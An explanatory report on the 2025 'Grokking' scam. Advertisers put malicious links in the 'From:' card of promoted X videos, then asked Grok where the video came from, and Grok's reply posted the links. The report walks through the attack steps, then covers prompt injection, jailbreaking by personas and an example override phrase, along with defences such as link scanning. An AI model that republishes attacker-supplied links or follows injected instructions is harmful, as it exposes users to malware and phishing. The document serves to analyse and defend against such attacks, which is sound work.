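# "Grokking": how scammers got X's Grok assistant to repeat malicious links in 2025

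## How did the scheme work?

"Grokking" is security researcher Nati Tal's name for a way of making Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, publish links to scams and malware. Tal, who heads Guardio Labs, the research arm of the security company Guardio, described the method in a thread on X on 3 September 2025, part of which ForkLog reproduced. Scammers paid X to show people videos with sexual bait, and put a malicious web address in the "From:" field, a small line under the video that names its source. Somebody then asked Grok where the video came from, and Grok replied publicly with the address as a clickable link. The term is unrelated to "grokking" in machine learning, which means a model's late and sudden jump from memorising its training examples to generalising from them.

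News outlets picked up the story within days, mostly by retelling Tal's thread and adding Guardio's answers to their questions. Several reports that agree are therefore little better evidence than one, and where they disagree, the most likely cause is that a writer reworded Tal's account. Even the thread's date is inconsistent. Gonzales (2025), in *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware*, gives it as 4 September, but the post that ForkLog embedded is dated 3 September.

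### Promoted posts and the @grok account

Malvertising is the use of paid advertising to send people to scams or malware. On X, it works through promoted posts, which advertisers pay X to show to more people. These posts carry a "Promoted" label, but users can like, repost and reply to them as they would any other post, according to X's *Creative ad specs*. Replies made the scheme possible because anyone replying to a post can tag @grok, the account the assistant uses to answer X users in public.

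That account was still fairly new as a public helper. Elon Musk, X's owner, announced on 7 March 2025 that users could "just reply to a post with @grok", in a post that KOCPC (2025) reproduced. xAI, the company that develops Grok, opened the feature to all X users in early August, with tighter limits for those who did not pay, according to Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, a study of how people use the account. In the last seven days of that month they counted more than 7.1 million posts asking Grok for a reply. One more question under one more video would not have stood out. (X has since limited the feature to paying subscribers, as Hüseynzadə (2026), in *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X*, reported in March 2026.)

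X also planned to add its "Explain this post" button to ads so that users could check advertisers' claims with Grok, Social Media Today reported.

### One ad, from upload to answer

Take an imaginary advertiser who wants visitors for clips.example, a placeholder address that leads nowhere.

The advertiser submits a short, suggestive video as a promoted post. X could stop the scheme at this stage. It tells advertisers that it "can" review ads before they run, and that an automatic process selects which ones to review, based partly on the account's history. X says a review generally covers the account's behaviour, profile, content and targeting. It also bans adult sexual content in ads worldwide, including innuendo and suggestive poses, so the video alone breaks the rules.

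Tal called it "a mystery" how such ads passed review, but it is less surprising given how many adult ads got through in 2022. Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2023), in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, collected 34,606 ads from July to December 2022, ran their text through a classifier for sexual content and checked the hits by hand. They found that 13,060 of the ads, nearly 38%, broke the adult-content rule. About 37% of the offending ads were still up two weeks later, and most of those followed one crude template, a full stop followed by a string of adult keywords. The audit covered the ads' text but not their videos, and it is three years older than Tal's thread, so it doesn't give a rate for 2025.

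The advertiser then wrote the caption "Wait for the end" and left out the web address. X had discouraged web addresses in ad text since late July 2025, so including one might have cost the advertiser money or led X to reject the ad. Leaving it out also meant that a check of the caption would find no link.

The address goes into the card instead, the block attached to a post that holds a picture or video together with its link. Viewers then see "From clips.example" in small text under the player. With a real scam domain, X should at this point compare the address with a blocklist, a list of addresses known to be harmful. X apparently did not, or did so badly. Tal went further and said, "There is no malicious link scanning whatsoever on X!", but an outsider can't know that. Harmful addresses got through this field, so any checks X ran there failed to stop them, though X may have scanned links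 elsewhere.

X then shows the ad to people who have never heard of the advertiser, and a reply appears underneath: "@grok where is this video from?" The question is ordinary, so an abuse filter would not flag it.

Who asks Grok the question is less certain than most reports suggest. Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X’s Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, attributes the question to "(likely) the same actors" who placed the ad. Hackread's *Scammers Exploit Grok AI With Video Ad Scam to Push Malware* drops the "likely". ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes the attackers asking from a second account, while Make Tech Easier's *How to Recognize Grokking On X and Avoid Being the Next Victim* describes ordinary users asking.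 "Likely" seems fair, because the advertisers had an obvious motive and could not count on a stranger to ask at the right moment. But it is still an inference, since none of these reports ties an asker's account to an advertiser's. The scheme works whoever asks, and curious viewers may well have asked some of the questions.

Grok processes the post and its card, then replies that the video comes from clips.example, with the address as a clickable link. X apparently had no check at this step either to block a harmful address before the reply was posted.

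The advertiser's link now appears in a reply by X's own assistant, rather than only in a line that few people read. The Hacker News quoted Tal's complaint that a link which X prohibits in ads "suddenly appears in a post by the system-trusted Grok account". Tal also argued that the repetition improves the domain's reputation and search ranking. That is plausible, but the coverage includes no measurements of either effect.

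Grok's replies usually get few views. Mei and colleagues sampled them from August to November 2025 and found that half had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. In this scheme, paid promotion brought in the viewers, and Grok's replies provided the link and the apparent endorsement. Some of the ads had millions of impressions, or displays on a screen. Grok answered only about 62% of the requests in that period, so a scammer might have had to ask more than once.

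### The "From:" field was small, and it was visible

Tal wrote that the malicious link "is hidden in the tiny 'From:' field below the video player". Many reports retelling this call the field itself hidden. ThaiCERT describes "a small, hidden data field", and Hackread writes of Grok reading "the hidden 'From:' field". WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, kept closer to Tal's wording and called the field small.

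X's published information about its posts fits Tal's version. Since early 2024, X has shown the word "From" and the site's domain below a link's preview picture, as NewscastStudio's *X restores link headlines* (2024) described. X warns developers who build ads through its software that a card's details are publicly visible once the post is up, and it describes a promoted video's title, description and call to action as "user-facing". The specifications for video ads list a headline of up to 70 characters and a URL, both separate from the text of the post, but no field called "From:".

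On the simplest reading, the "From:" line was the label that X makes from the card's URL, so the scammers had used the normal field for an ad's destination. Make Tech Easier says instead that the field is meant for the username of whoever posted the video. This is plausible because X puts a clickable credit to the original poster under a reused video, as Gadgets To Use's *4 Ways to Share Video on Twitter or X Without Retweeting* (2023) explained. A viewer who asks where a clip is from could also reasonably expect a username. But Tal wrote of "video card" ads, which fits the first reading better.

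If the first reading is right and the card already held a link, the scammers probably used Grok because few people would have clicked the card. NewscastStudio complained that readers might not realise such previews were clickable at all, and a domain in small type is easy to miss. Grok's reply put the link in plain text under the name of an account that people trusted.

The word "hidden" may also be partly right. The label NewscastStudio described shows only a domain, but BleepingComputer and ForkLog reported that Grok gave the full address. If both descriptions hold for these ads, the rest of the address was in the card's data, where viewers couldn't see it until Grok posted it.

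### X restricted links in ads but did not ban them

The sources also disagree about the rule the scammers were getting around. WeLiveSecurity describes a "ban on links in promoted posts", which it says X designed to fight malvertising. The Hacker News reported that promoted ads may contain only text, images or videos. According to ForkLog, X blocks ads with a link in the main text, while Make Tech Easier says X allows links if it approves them.

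X's own documents show that it has no general ban on links in ads, and sending people to other websites is a good part of what it sells to advertisers. Under its ad specifications, each link in the text of a post uses up 23 characters. Image and video ads have URL fields, a "Learn more" button leads to an outside site, and carousel ads can have up to six web destinations.

At the end of July 2025, X introduced a Quality Policy under which ads should not include URLs in their text. *X Releases New Advertising "Quality Policy," Limiting Emoji Use*, a post on the law firm blog Advertising Law Updates, found the consequences unclear. X would apparently refuse to run ads with some breaches, such as hashtags, while others, such as too many emojis, would only lower an ad's quality score and so raise its price. The post did not say which treatment URLs would get. ContentGrip's *X’s new ad policy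 rewards visual polish over clickbait* described the standards as guidance for the time being, with stricter enforcement to come, and reported that ads with links would cost more and reach fewer people. An April 2026 version of X's *Quality policy* does not mention URLs in ad text, so X may have dropped the rule.

X restricted links in ads more to improve how the ads looked than to stop malware. Its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, promised ads with "no more clunky hashtags, over-the-top emojis, or distracting URLs", though ContentGrip reports that an X executive also wanted to combat "spammy-type advertising". A rule about whether an address may appear in a caption doesn't establish where the address leads, and an advertiser can comply by moving the link a few lines down.

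X's *Deceptive and Fraudulent Content* policy prohibits scams and clickbait in ads. It also prohibits excessive redirects and cloaking, which means showing a reviewer one page and the public another. The sites the scammers linked to broke these rules, and X apparently failed to enforce them.

### Where the links led

Guardio told The Hacker News that the links sent people into dubious advertising networks through "smartlinks", also known as direct links. A smartlink is a single address that an advertising network gives to someone who can supply visitors. The network pays for the traffic and decides what each visitor will see. People with no malware or fake shop of their own could therefore make money by buying advertising on X and selling the resulting clicks to a network.

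The sorting happens in a traffic distribution system, a network of redirects that can send visitors to different pages based on details such as their country or device. If clips.example were real, one person might land on a dubious dating offer and another on a page that installs malware. A reviewer who followed the same link might see something harmless, so reviewers learn little from a single test click.

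Guardio assessed that the domains in these ads all belonged to the same traffic distribution system. This is some evidence that the many accounts shared a supplier, but weaker evidence that a single gang ran them, because unrelated customers can send traffic through the same system.

Some of the links led to fake CAPTCHA pages. A real CAPTCHA is a small test that websites use to tell people from bots. The fake version looks similar, but its instructions trick visitors into helping the attacker, for instance by installing something harmful. Other links led to information-stealing malware, which copies saved passwords and similar data from a computer and sends them to whoever controls the malware. According to WeLiveSecurity, links also led to forms that collect login details, which attackers can use to take over accounts or steal identities.

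As Make Tech Easier pointed out, a person had to click the link to become a victim; seeing the ad or reading Grok's reply was not enough. On a fake CAPTCHA page, the visitor also had to follow the instructions.

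## How many people did it reach, and what did X do?

Nobody outside X knows how many people clicked the links. The public figures cover accounts, posts and views, and nearly all come from Guardio.

In early September 2025, Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts running the scheme "over the past few days". Each had published hundreds or even thousands of similar posts. The accounts seemed to post nonstop for several days, until X suspended them. Guardio thought the operation looked "very organized".

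Those figures could mean 40,000 posts, if 200 accounts made 200 each, or 1.8 million, if 900 accounts made 2,000 each. The Hacker News didn't report how Guardio searched, or whether it counted the accounts or estimated their number. It's also unclear how many of the posts were ads. An account could have paid to promote a handful of posts and published the rest for free, and "similar posts" might include the replies that tagged Grok. The figures are good evidence that this was more than a few scammers trying something once, but they are too vague for a precise estimate of its size.

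### From views to victims

Reported view counts vary. The Hacker News reported hundreds of thousands of impressions and quoted Tal about a post with millions. Hackread reported that some campaigns had passed 5 million views, but didn't give a source or explain whether a "campaign" meant one ad or many. Impressions include repeat views by the same person, so they don't measure how many people saw the ads.

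X displayed an ad millions of times, not a malicious website. Some writers treated these displays as a count of people harmed, or came close to doing so. Gonzales, for example, wrote that the method had "already exposed millions of people to malicious websites".

Most viewers probably never clicked a malicious link. If one view in a thousand led to a click, 5 million views would produce 5,000 visits. At one in 100,000, they would produce 50. Both rates are hypothetical, because neither Guardio nor X appears to have published the real one. There also seems to be no public count of infected computers, stolen passwords or money lost. X runs both the ads and the @grok account, so it is in the best position to find out how many people clicked.

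The view counts are also for the ads, not for Grok's replies. Like Mei and colleagues, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that Grok's replies usually had small audiences. Across 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Replies under a heavily promoted video presumably got many more impressions. Knowles (2025), in *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links*, a report for the Chicago television station ABC7, described the links as appearing at the very top of a thread. Still, nobody has published view counts for the replies that contained them. Tal's claim that the links were spreading "straight into millions of feeds" fairly described the ads' reach, but the replies may have reached far fewer people.

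### How much rests on Guardio

Guardio sells protection against online scams, so it gains from publicity about a new one. That is a reason to want a second source for its numbers, but not to think it invented the scheme. The ads and Grok's answers were public, and Tal published screenshots of them. X could have disputed them in detail if they had been fake.

Hackread, Apostol's *Grok AI Exploited in Sophisticated Malware Distribution Scheme Dubbed ‘Grokking’* (2025), and SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) all quote the same three experts from the security companies Black Duck and Deepwatch. The experts discuss Guardio's findings but report no sightings of their own.

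In October, KnowBe4's *Attackers Abuse Grok to Spread Phishing Links* (2025) attributed the news to "researchers at ESET", a second security company, but the ESET passage it quotes describes the steps that Tal had described a month earlier and gives no count of accounts or victims. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, also reported ESET's warning and wrote of the "potential to reach millions of viewers", which refers to possible reach. The existence of the scheme is therefore well supported, but the number of accounts is based on one company's claim.

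### Did Grok's name make the links more credible?

Tal argued that a link benefited from appearing in a post by X's own assistant. Apostol went further, writing that Grok's reply increased "user trust and click-through rates", but did not give a rate.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people click a link more often when Grok repeats it. Such a test could show one group the address in the "From:" field and another group the same address in a reply by Grok, then compare the clicks. Ideally, a third group would see it in a reply by an ordinary account, to help tell whether people clicked because they trusted Grok or just because they could now see the link. Without such a test, the evidence has to come from studies of other things people do with Grok.

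Many X users ask Grok whether something is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X, between February and September 2025 (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026). Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok and found that users often brought it into political disputes as an "authoritative arbiter" (*@GrokSet*, 2026).

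People who ask Grok a question don't necessarily trust its answer. Some tag it to mock whoever wrote the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) had an AI model sort 47,899 requests for verification from early 2026, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they showed AI fact-checks to people in a survey of 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's name may therefore have made a link more credible to some readers and less credible to others. The experiment was about factual claims, though, and someone deciding whether to click through to an adult video may not care much about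 the assistant's politics.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) provides similar indirect evidence from an experiment with ChatGPT. In it, 1,000 participants rated 21 political headlines, some accompanied by ChatGPT's assessment of their credibility. These assessments had more influence than institutional labels or counts of likes and shares. But they were about credibility, whereas Grok's replies only gave the source of a video, so readers had to infer any endorsement.

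Two other findings count slightly against the claim. Migliarini and colleagues compared replies within the same conversations and estimated that Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses than people's. This is weak evidence about trust, since someone looking for an adult video has good reason to click a link without publicly liking the reply. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers to requests for verification named a source or gave a link, so users may not have been used to following links from Grok. But their data are from January and February 2026, and asking where a video came from calls for a link more than asking "is this true?" does.

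Grok's replies probably brought the scammers extra clicks, but visibility alone could explain them. Bobek and colleagues note that their study did not capture users' trust in Grok, and no one has yet measured how much users trust the links it posts.

### The claim about search rankings

Tal's claim that Grok's replies raised the links' search ranking has some basis, because search engines rank a page partly by the links to it from other websites.

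Websites can withhold this help by labelling an outgoing link "nofollow", a request that search engines not count it as a recommendation. Sites where anybody can post often do this to discourage spam. If X labelled the links in Grok's replies this way, the replies probably did little for the scammers' rankings. None of the reports on the scheme discusses how X labelled them, and nobody appears to have compared a domain's ranking before and after Grok repeated it. *Scammers exploit X's Grok chatbot to spread malware* (Apostol and Edwin O., 2025) nevertheless presents the boost as a fact.

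Tal's claim about "domain reputation" is vaguer and weaker than the one about credibility. The term usually refers to the scores that security filters and email services give web addresses, and there is no evidence that any of them raised an address's score because Grok had mentioned it. The scammers also had less use for search traffic than most spammers do, since they were already paying X for an audience.

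### What X did about it

X's only reported action against the scheme was suspending accounts. According to Guardio, X suspended them "for violating platform policies", but it is not known which policies, or whether X had noticed Grok's role. An account that can post for several days before it is suspended has time to make money, and Make Tech Easier reported that new accounts appeared as X banned old ones. Suspending an advertiser also wouldn't necessarily remove Grok's answer, because Grok posted it from its own account. It is not known whether X deleted those answers.

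Other users were unlikely to add a warning. X's Community Notes system lets volunteers write corrections, which appear under a post if enough other volunteers rate them helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the posts people had asked Grok about received any note, displayed or not. When a post did get a note rated helpful, the first one came a median of 21 hours after the post went up.

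Tal reported the problem to X and received unofficial confirmation that the report had reached Grok's engineers, according to the BleepingComputer article that Digitpatrox reposted. BleepingComputer asked X whether it knew about the abuse and planned to act on it, but received no answer before publishing. Edwin O. gave the same account of X's response when he retold the article on 10 September.

On 5 September, ThaiCERT wrote that "fixes are underway", citing only the BleepingComputer article. The reposted version of that article lists "potential solutions" but does not mention X working on any of them, so ThaiCERT most likely mistook suggestions for plans. Someone at X may have started on a fix, since engineers had apparently received the report, but ThaiCERT's notice isn't evidence of it.

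xAI had responded coolly to security reports before. Willison (2024), in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quoted a researcher who had told the company about several ways to manipulate Grok and had answered its questions for weeks. xAI closed every report as "Informational", a label that companies generally use for reports they don't regard as flaws needing a fix. Those were different problems, and xAI may have handled Tal's report differently.

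X's first known public response came more than three months after Tal's thread. When ABC7 asked about the scheme for Knowles's report of 23 December 2025, X replied only that it wasn't true. X may have meant that Grok had never repeated malicious links, which would contradict Tal's screenshots. Or it may have meant that Grok no longer did so, though it would then have been natural to mention a fix. Without details, the denial is hard to weigh against evidence that people could see for themselves in September.

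It is also unclear whether the scheme was still running in December. Knowles called it "new" and described it in the present tense, but relied on Tal and other security experts and did not date any particular ad. No later sighting, fix or statement from X appears to be public as of December 2026. Scammers may have abandoned the scheme, X may have fixed the problem without announcing it, or the ads may have continued without anyone writing about them.

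Wack and Warren noted in October 2026 that Grok was answering only paying subscribers at times of high demand, a narrower limit than the one Hüseynzadə had reported in March. Neither describes the limit as a response to the scam. It could have made the scheme slightly harder, but people who were already buying ads could presumably afford a subscription for the account that asked the question.

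## Why did Grok repeat the links, and was this prompt injection?

Grok repeated the links because they answered the question. Someone asked where a video came from, the card under the video showed a web address, and Grok gave that address. A helpful person who could see the whole card but had no way to test the link might well have replied the same way.

People often ask Grok questions like where a video came from. Bobek and colleagues classed 54.4% of the prompts they studied as requests for fact-checking or context, a category that would include such questions.

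Grok runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to the text it receives. When somebody tags @grok, X's software has to pass the model both the question and the post. For the imaginary clips.example ad, that text might include the caption "Wait for the end", the source "clips.example" and the question "where is this video from?" A model that answers questions will respond to that text with the address. X hasn't published what the model received for the real ads, but it must have included the address, since Grok repeated it.

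Grok accurately reported the source named in the card, but the clip may not have come from there. The advertiser had chosen the address and could have copied the video from anywhere.

A model can't tell from a domain name that a link leads to malware, so other software would have had to check Grok's replies. X apparently had no such check.

### What @grok's instructions covered

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before it reads a user's message. xAI published one for @grok in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduced it. Under this prompt, the model received an analysis of the post and wrote a reply of up to 750 characters based on it. It was supposed to be "extremely skeptical", to treat the analysis as a "first-pass internet search" and to admit when it was unsure. These cautions concern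 whether claims are true, and the prompt had no rule against posting links or instruction to consider whether they were safe.

According to the Grok 4 system prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), Grok's separate chat assistant could analyse X posts "and their links". The @grok account had its own prompt, so this is only a hint about how the public replies worked.

By 13 July 2025, the published @grok prompt also contained warnings such as "do not blindly trust sources". Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, tested their effect using 60 scenarios he wrote with the help of another AI model. In each, Grok 3 had to decide whether to pass a dubious document, such as an advertisement for an implausibly good investment, on to a user. It passed on 55 with a generic prompt, 39 with xAI's prompt, and 42 with xAI's prompt minus the warnings, so the warnings made a difference of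 only three scenarios. These rates don't carry over to the scam, because deciding whether to recommend an investment is a different task from naming a video's source. But they suggest that general advice to be sceptical would not have been much protection.

xAI had once told @grok not to post links at all. On 8 July 2025, the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and the company apologised later that week, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. In its full statement, xAI (2025) explained that an update had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to the system for 16 hours. One of them was "Do not provide any links or citations in the response." xAI then deleted the whole set.

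The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that this deletion enabled the scam two months later. The line was already obsolete before the accident brought it back, so deleting it probably restored the previous arrangement, and the prompt published in May had no ban on links either. xAI didn't include the line among the three it blamed for the offensive replies, and it appeared under the heading "Formatting", next to advice on tone and language. It was probably a rule about style rather than security.

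It's also unclear what instructions @grok had in September. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copies by hand, so they could differ from what Grok was using. Willison also reported that xAI announced more changes to Grok 4's prompts within days, after the model had searched the web for its own surname and for Elon Musk's opinions. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated its public collection on 18 November 2025. Even a copy published during the scam might not match the prompt Grok was using when it replied.

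### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a model makes it act against its operator's or user's wishes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison recalled coining the term and naming it after SQL injection. In that older attack, an attacker types part of a database command into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive instructions and other material as one run of text and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

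In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will read during a task, such as a web page or a post. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They found, for instance, that invisible instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the chatbot beside that page.

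Greshake and colleagues anticipated much of the Grok scheme in their paper. They listed social media posts as one place to plant malicious prompts and warned that models could spread malware by suggesting harmful links. They also noted that a chatbot's ability to turn text into hyperlinks could make a scam look more legitimate.

WeLiveSecurity classifies the case as indirect prompt injection, in which it says the malicious instruction is "usually hidden in data" that the model processes as part of a legitimate task. But the hidden item it describes in the Grok case is a malicious link, and it doesn't identify any instruction.

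The main objection to calling this prompt injection is that the real cards, as far as anyone has reported, contained only an address. An injected version of the clips.example ad might have included a sentence in the card telling Grok to recommend the site and call it safe. WeLiveSecurity itself gives a clearer example of injection, in which somebody hides a prompt in a forum comment and a model that summarises the thread then suggests a phishing site. The hidden text in that example changes what the model does, whereas Grok treated the scammers' cards as it would have treated an honest advertiser's.

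Grok was answering a real question, not obeying a disguised command, although KnowBe4 wrote that attackers trick it "into thinking it's answering a question". The scammers also didn't have to get Grok past its safety rules, which Migliarini and colleagues found users could do by asking it to play a persona or by getting it to mirror their tone. Tal told Knowles that the scammers "actually manipulated Grok", which is fair if it means that they arranged what Grok would read, but misleading if it suggests that they changed how Grok behaved.

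Andrew Bolster of the security company Black Duck took a position in between. He told SecureWorld that with AI, "the injection isn't a bug, it's a feature", because a model responds to its input whether or not the input is malicious. He then described the scheme as using the model "as an amplifier for uncontrolled content". The second description is more accurate, because the content Grok drew on contained no command to repeat the address.

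### What depends on the label

The case can count as indirect prompt injection under the broad definition above, because the scammers supplied text that led Grok to publish links X presumably didn't want it to publish. But that definition would also cover many cases in which a model simply repeats something false or harmful it has read. Greshake and colleagues wrote of planting prompts, and Willison describes the underlying problem as models following instructions in content. This case wasn't injection if injection requires an instruction.

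The narrower meaning is more useful here because it shows which defences would miss the attack. If X had scanned every post for hidden commands, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, the detector could have worked correctly and still passed both the domain name in the card and the ordinary question in the reply. Likewise, a company that tested its assistant only against hidden commands could get a perfect result and still be open to this scheme.

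Schlichtkrull offers a better classification, which sorts attacks by whether the attacker gives the model input directly or leaves material for it to find, and by whether the material contains malicious instructions or malicious data. He calls the combination of found material and malicious data an "attack by content", and argues that defences aimed at hidden commands don't work against it. His examples of the harm that existing systems do include forwarding phishing links to their users.

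The scheme mostly fits that category. Schlichtkrull describes attacks by content as making a system accept a false claim, such as a fake refund offer, but Grok could repeat the address clips.example without accepting any false claim about it. Even an accurate reply that the card linked to clips.example and that the video's real origin was unknown would have given readers a link to click.

Rejecting the injection label also carries some risk. Willison complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) often ignore prompt injection as somebody else's problem. A platform could make a similar mistake by deciding that a case without hidden commands isn't a security flaw. WeLiveSecurity's advice to treat what public AI bots post as untrusted is sound whichever definition one uses.

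### The "lethal trifecta" is about stolen data

Bolster also told SecureWorld that Grok fits what some people call the "lethal trifecta". Willison uses this phrase for an AI system that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could control, and can send information out. Together, these features let an attacker steal a user's data. For example, an attacker could email someone's AI assistant with instructions to forward that person's password-reset messages.

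The Grok scheme involved untrusted content, since the advertiser wrote the card, and Grok could communicate with the outside world by replying in public. But the scheme didn't need private data. The video, the card and the question were all visible on X, and the attackers supplied the address that Grok published. Some victims may have lost passwords to malware after clicking, but the malware would have taken them from the victims' own computers, without using any access Grok had.

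Bolster may still be right about Grok as a product. Willison notes that researchers had found a data-stealing attack of this kind in Grok in December 2024. But the trifecta does little to explain this scam. Willison advises against combining the three features, and X could have followed that advice by denying @grok all access to private data, but Grok would still have published the links.

### Grok as a confused deputy

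The confused deputy, an older idea from computer security, explains more. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is tricked by the caller into misusing it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and choose the file where it saved debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory called SYSX because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had no authority to write to the billing file, named it as the place to save the debugging information, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

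The parts of Hardy's story correspond to the Grok scheme as follows:

| Tymshare | X |
|---|---|
| The customer | The advertiser, with the help of whoever asked the question |
| The compiler | Grok |
| The file name that the customer supplied | The address in the "From:" field |
| The compiler's permission to write in SYSX | Grok's ability to post as X's own assistant |
| The overwritten billing records | A malicious link under @grok's name |

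In both cases the harmful input was an ordinary value in its proper place, a file name for the compiler and a web address for Grok. Neither input had to contain a hidden command to cause harm. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. Similarly, Grok answered a user's question with an advertiser's material and published the answer with the standing that X had given Grok.

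Hardy also insisted that the code for saving the debugging information was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when they gave the compiler extra permission for a different purpose. Similarly, in a private chat, Grok would have given a possibly harmful address only to the person who asked for it. Once X let Grok reply in public, the same answer could reach everyone reading the replies to a heavily promoted video, and it appeared under the assistant's name.

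The comparison is weakest on authority. Tymshare's customer could not have changed the billing file without the compiler, whereas a scammer on X could presumably have posted the link in a reply from an ordinary account, though not as @grok. The scammer therefore gained mostly the use of Grok's reputation. If that reputation brought few extra clicks, Grok was more a convenient way to make a small link easier to see than a confused deputy.

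*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's idea to AI agents more generally and recommends his solution, capabilities. With capabilities, a customer who names a file must also supply the permission to write to it, so the compiler never uses its own permission on the customer's behalf. Reputation is harder to divide this way, because readers see one account name above a reply even when an advertiser supplied the link.

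## What would stop this kind of manipulation, and what do later cases show?

According to Digitpatrox's repost, Tal proposed that X scan every field of an ad, block hidden links, and have Grok check links against blocklists before repeating them. Each measure would interrupt the scheme at a different step.

### Scanning every field of an ad

X could stop the clips.example ad before anybody saw it by checking the address in the card against a blocklist when the advertiser submits the ad, and refusing the ad if the address is listed. Chad Cragle of Deepwatch recommended the same measure in comments to SecureWorld. The check should take little extra work, since X already needs the address to build the card. The main drawback is that X would sometimes reject an honest advertiser.

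The easiest way for scammers to evade a list of known phishing domains is to register a new domain. The phishing detector in *CyberSentinel* (2025) first checks whether a link's domain exactly matches one on such a list, so a new domain passes this check. The detector then looks for suspicious features in unlisted addresses, such as words that phishers often combine with brand names, but the paper acknowledges that these are "not conclusive proof".

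*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) gives a fuller set of rules for an AI research assistant. They flag links that use a raw numerical address, contain an @ sign that can disguise the real destination, go through a link shortener or imitate a trusted brand. clips.example would pass all of these checks, because a scammer promising an adult video doesn't need to imitate a brand like PayPal. The system also gives flagged sources a very low score rather than strictly excluding them.

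Other researchers try to find malicious domains before they appear on blocklists. *MANTIS* (2025), for example, uses the poor reputation of the infrastructure that hosts them. Checking the infrastructure makes sense in the Grok case because Guardio thought all the domains belonged to one traffic distribution system. A scammer can quickly replace a single domain, such as clips.example, but replacing a whole network of redirects is harder. X could follow each link to its final destination and block any that passed through a network it knew to be malicious.

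The network's operators could respond by sending X's scanner to a harmless page. X would then have to scan from devices that look like ordinary users' in several countries. It would also have to rescan after approving the ad, because the operators can change the destination at any time. Scanning would still make the scheme less profitable, because the scammers would need seven times as many domains if each lasted a day instead of a week.

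### Blocking hidden links

It's unclear what this would mean in practice, because the "From:" line was visible and was probably the normal label for an ad's destination. If X blocked every link outside a post's text, Grok would have no address in the card to repeat, but X would also lose the video ads that send customers to honest shops. X was already discouraging links in the text, so advertisers would have had almost nowhere left to put them.

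X could instead withhold the card's address from Grok, which would cost less but make Grok worse at telling users who was behind an ad. Scammers might then move the address into the picture, the account's profile or an unpaid reply, though nobody seems to have tested whether Grok would read it there.

Dataconomy, a technology news site, turned this proposal into advice for users, writing that Tal told them to "enable hidden link blocking features". BleepingComputer's report describes changes that only X could make, and none of the other reports mentions such a setting.

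### Checking links before Grok repeats them

Here X would check links as the last step. After Grok drafted its answer, other software would look up the address on a blocklist, and X would remove the link if it was listed.

Google was already doing this when Tal published his thread. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) described how Google's assistant, Gemini, checks links using Safe Browsing, the company's service for identifying dangerous sites. If Gemini summarises an email that contains an unsafe link, the user sees "suspicious link removed" instead of the link. Google gave no figure for how many unsafe links get through.

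A check at this step would cover links from anywhere, including ordinary posts and web pages. It would also happen after the ad review, so more malicious domains might be on the blocklist by then. A domain that nobody had reported would still pass. Because Grok's replies stay up, X could limit the damage by rechecking old ones whenever the blocklist changed.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of approved sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on an approved domain can end on an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, which people learn to click through.

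OpenAI instead lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, a program that records public pages, has already found that exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. The check is meant to stop attackers from sending private data out inside a web address, and OpenAI says it doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy. If X used this check for Grok, it would probably catch brand-new addresses, but only until a crawler found them through one of the ads.

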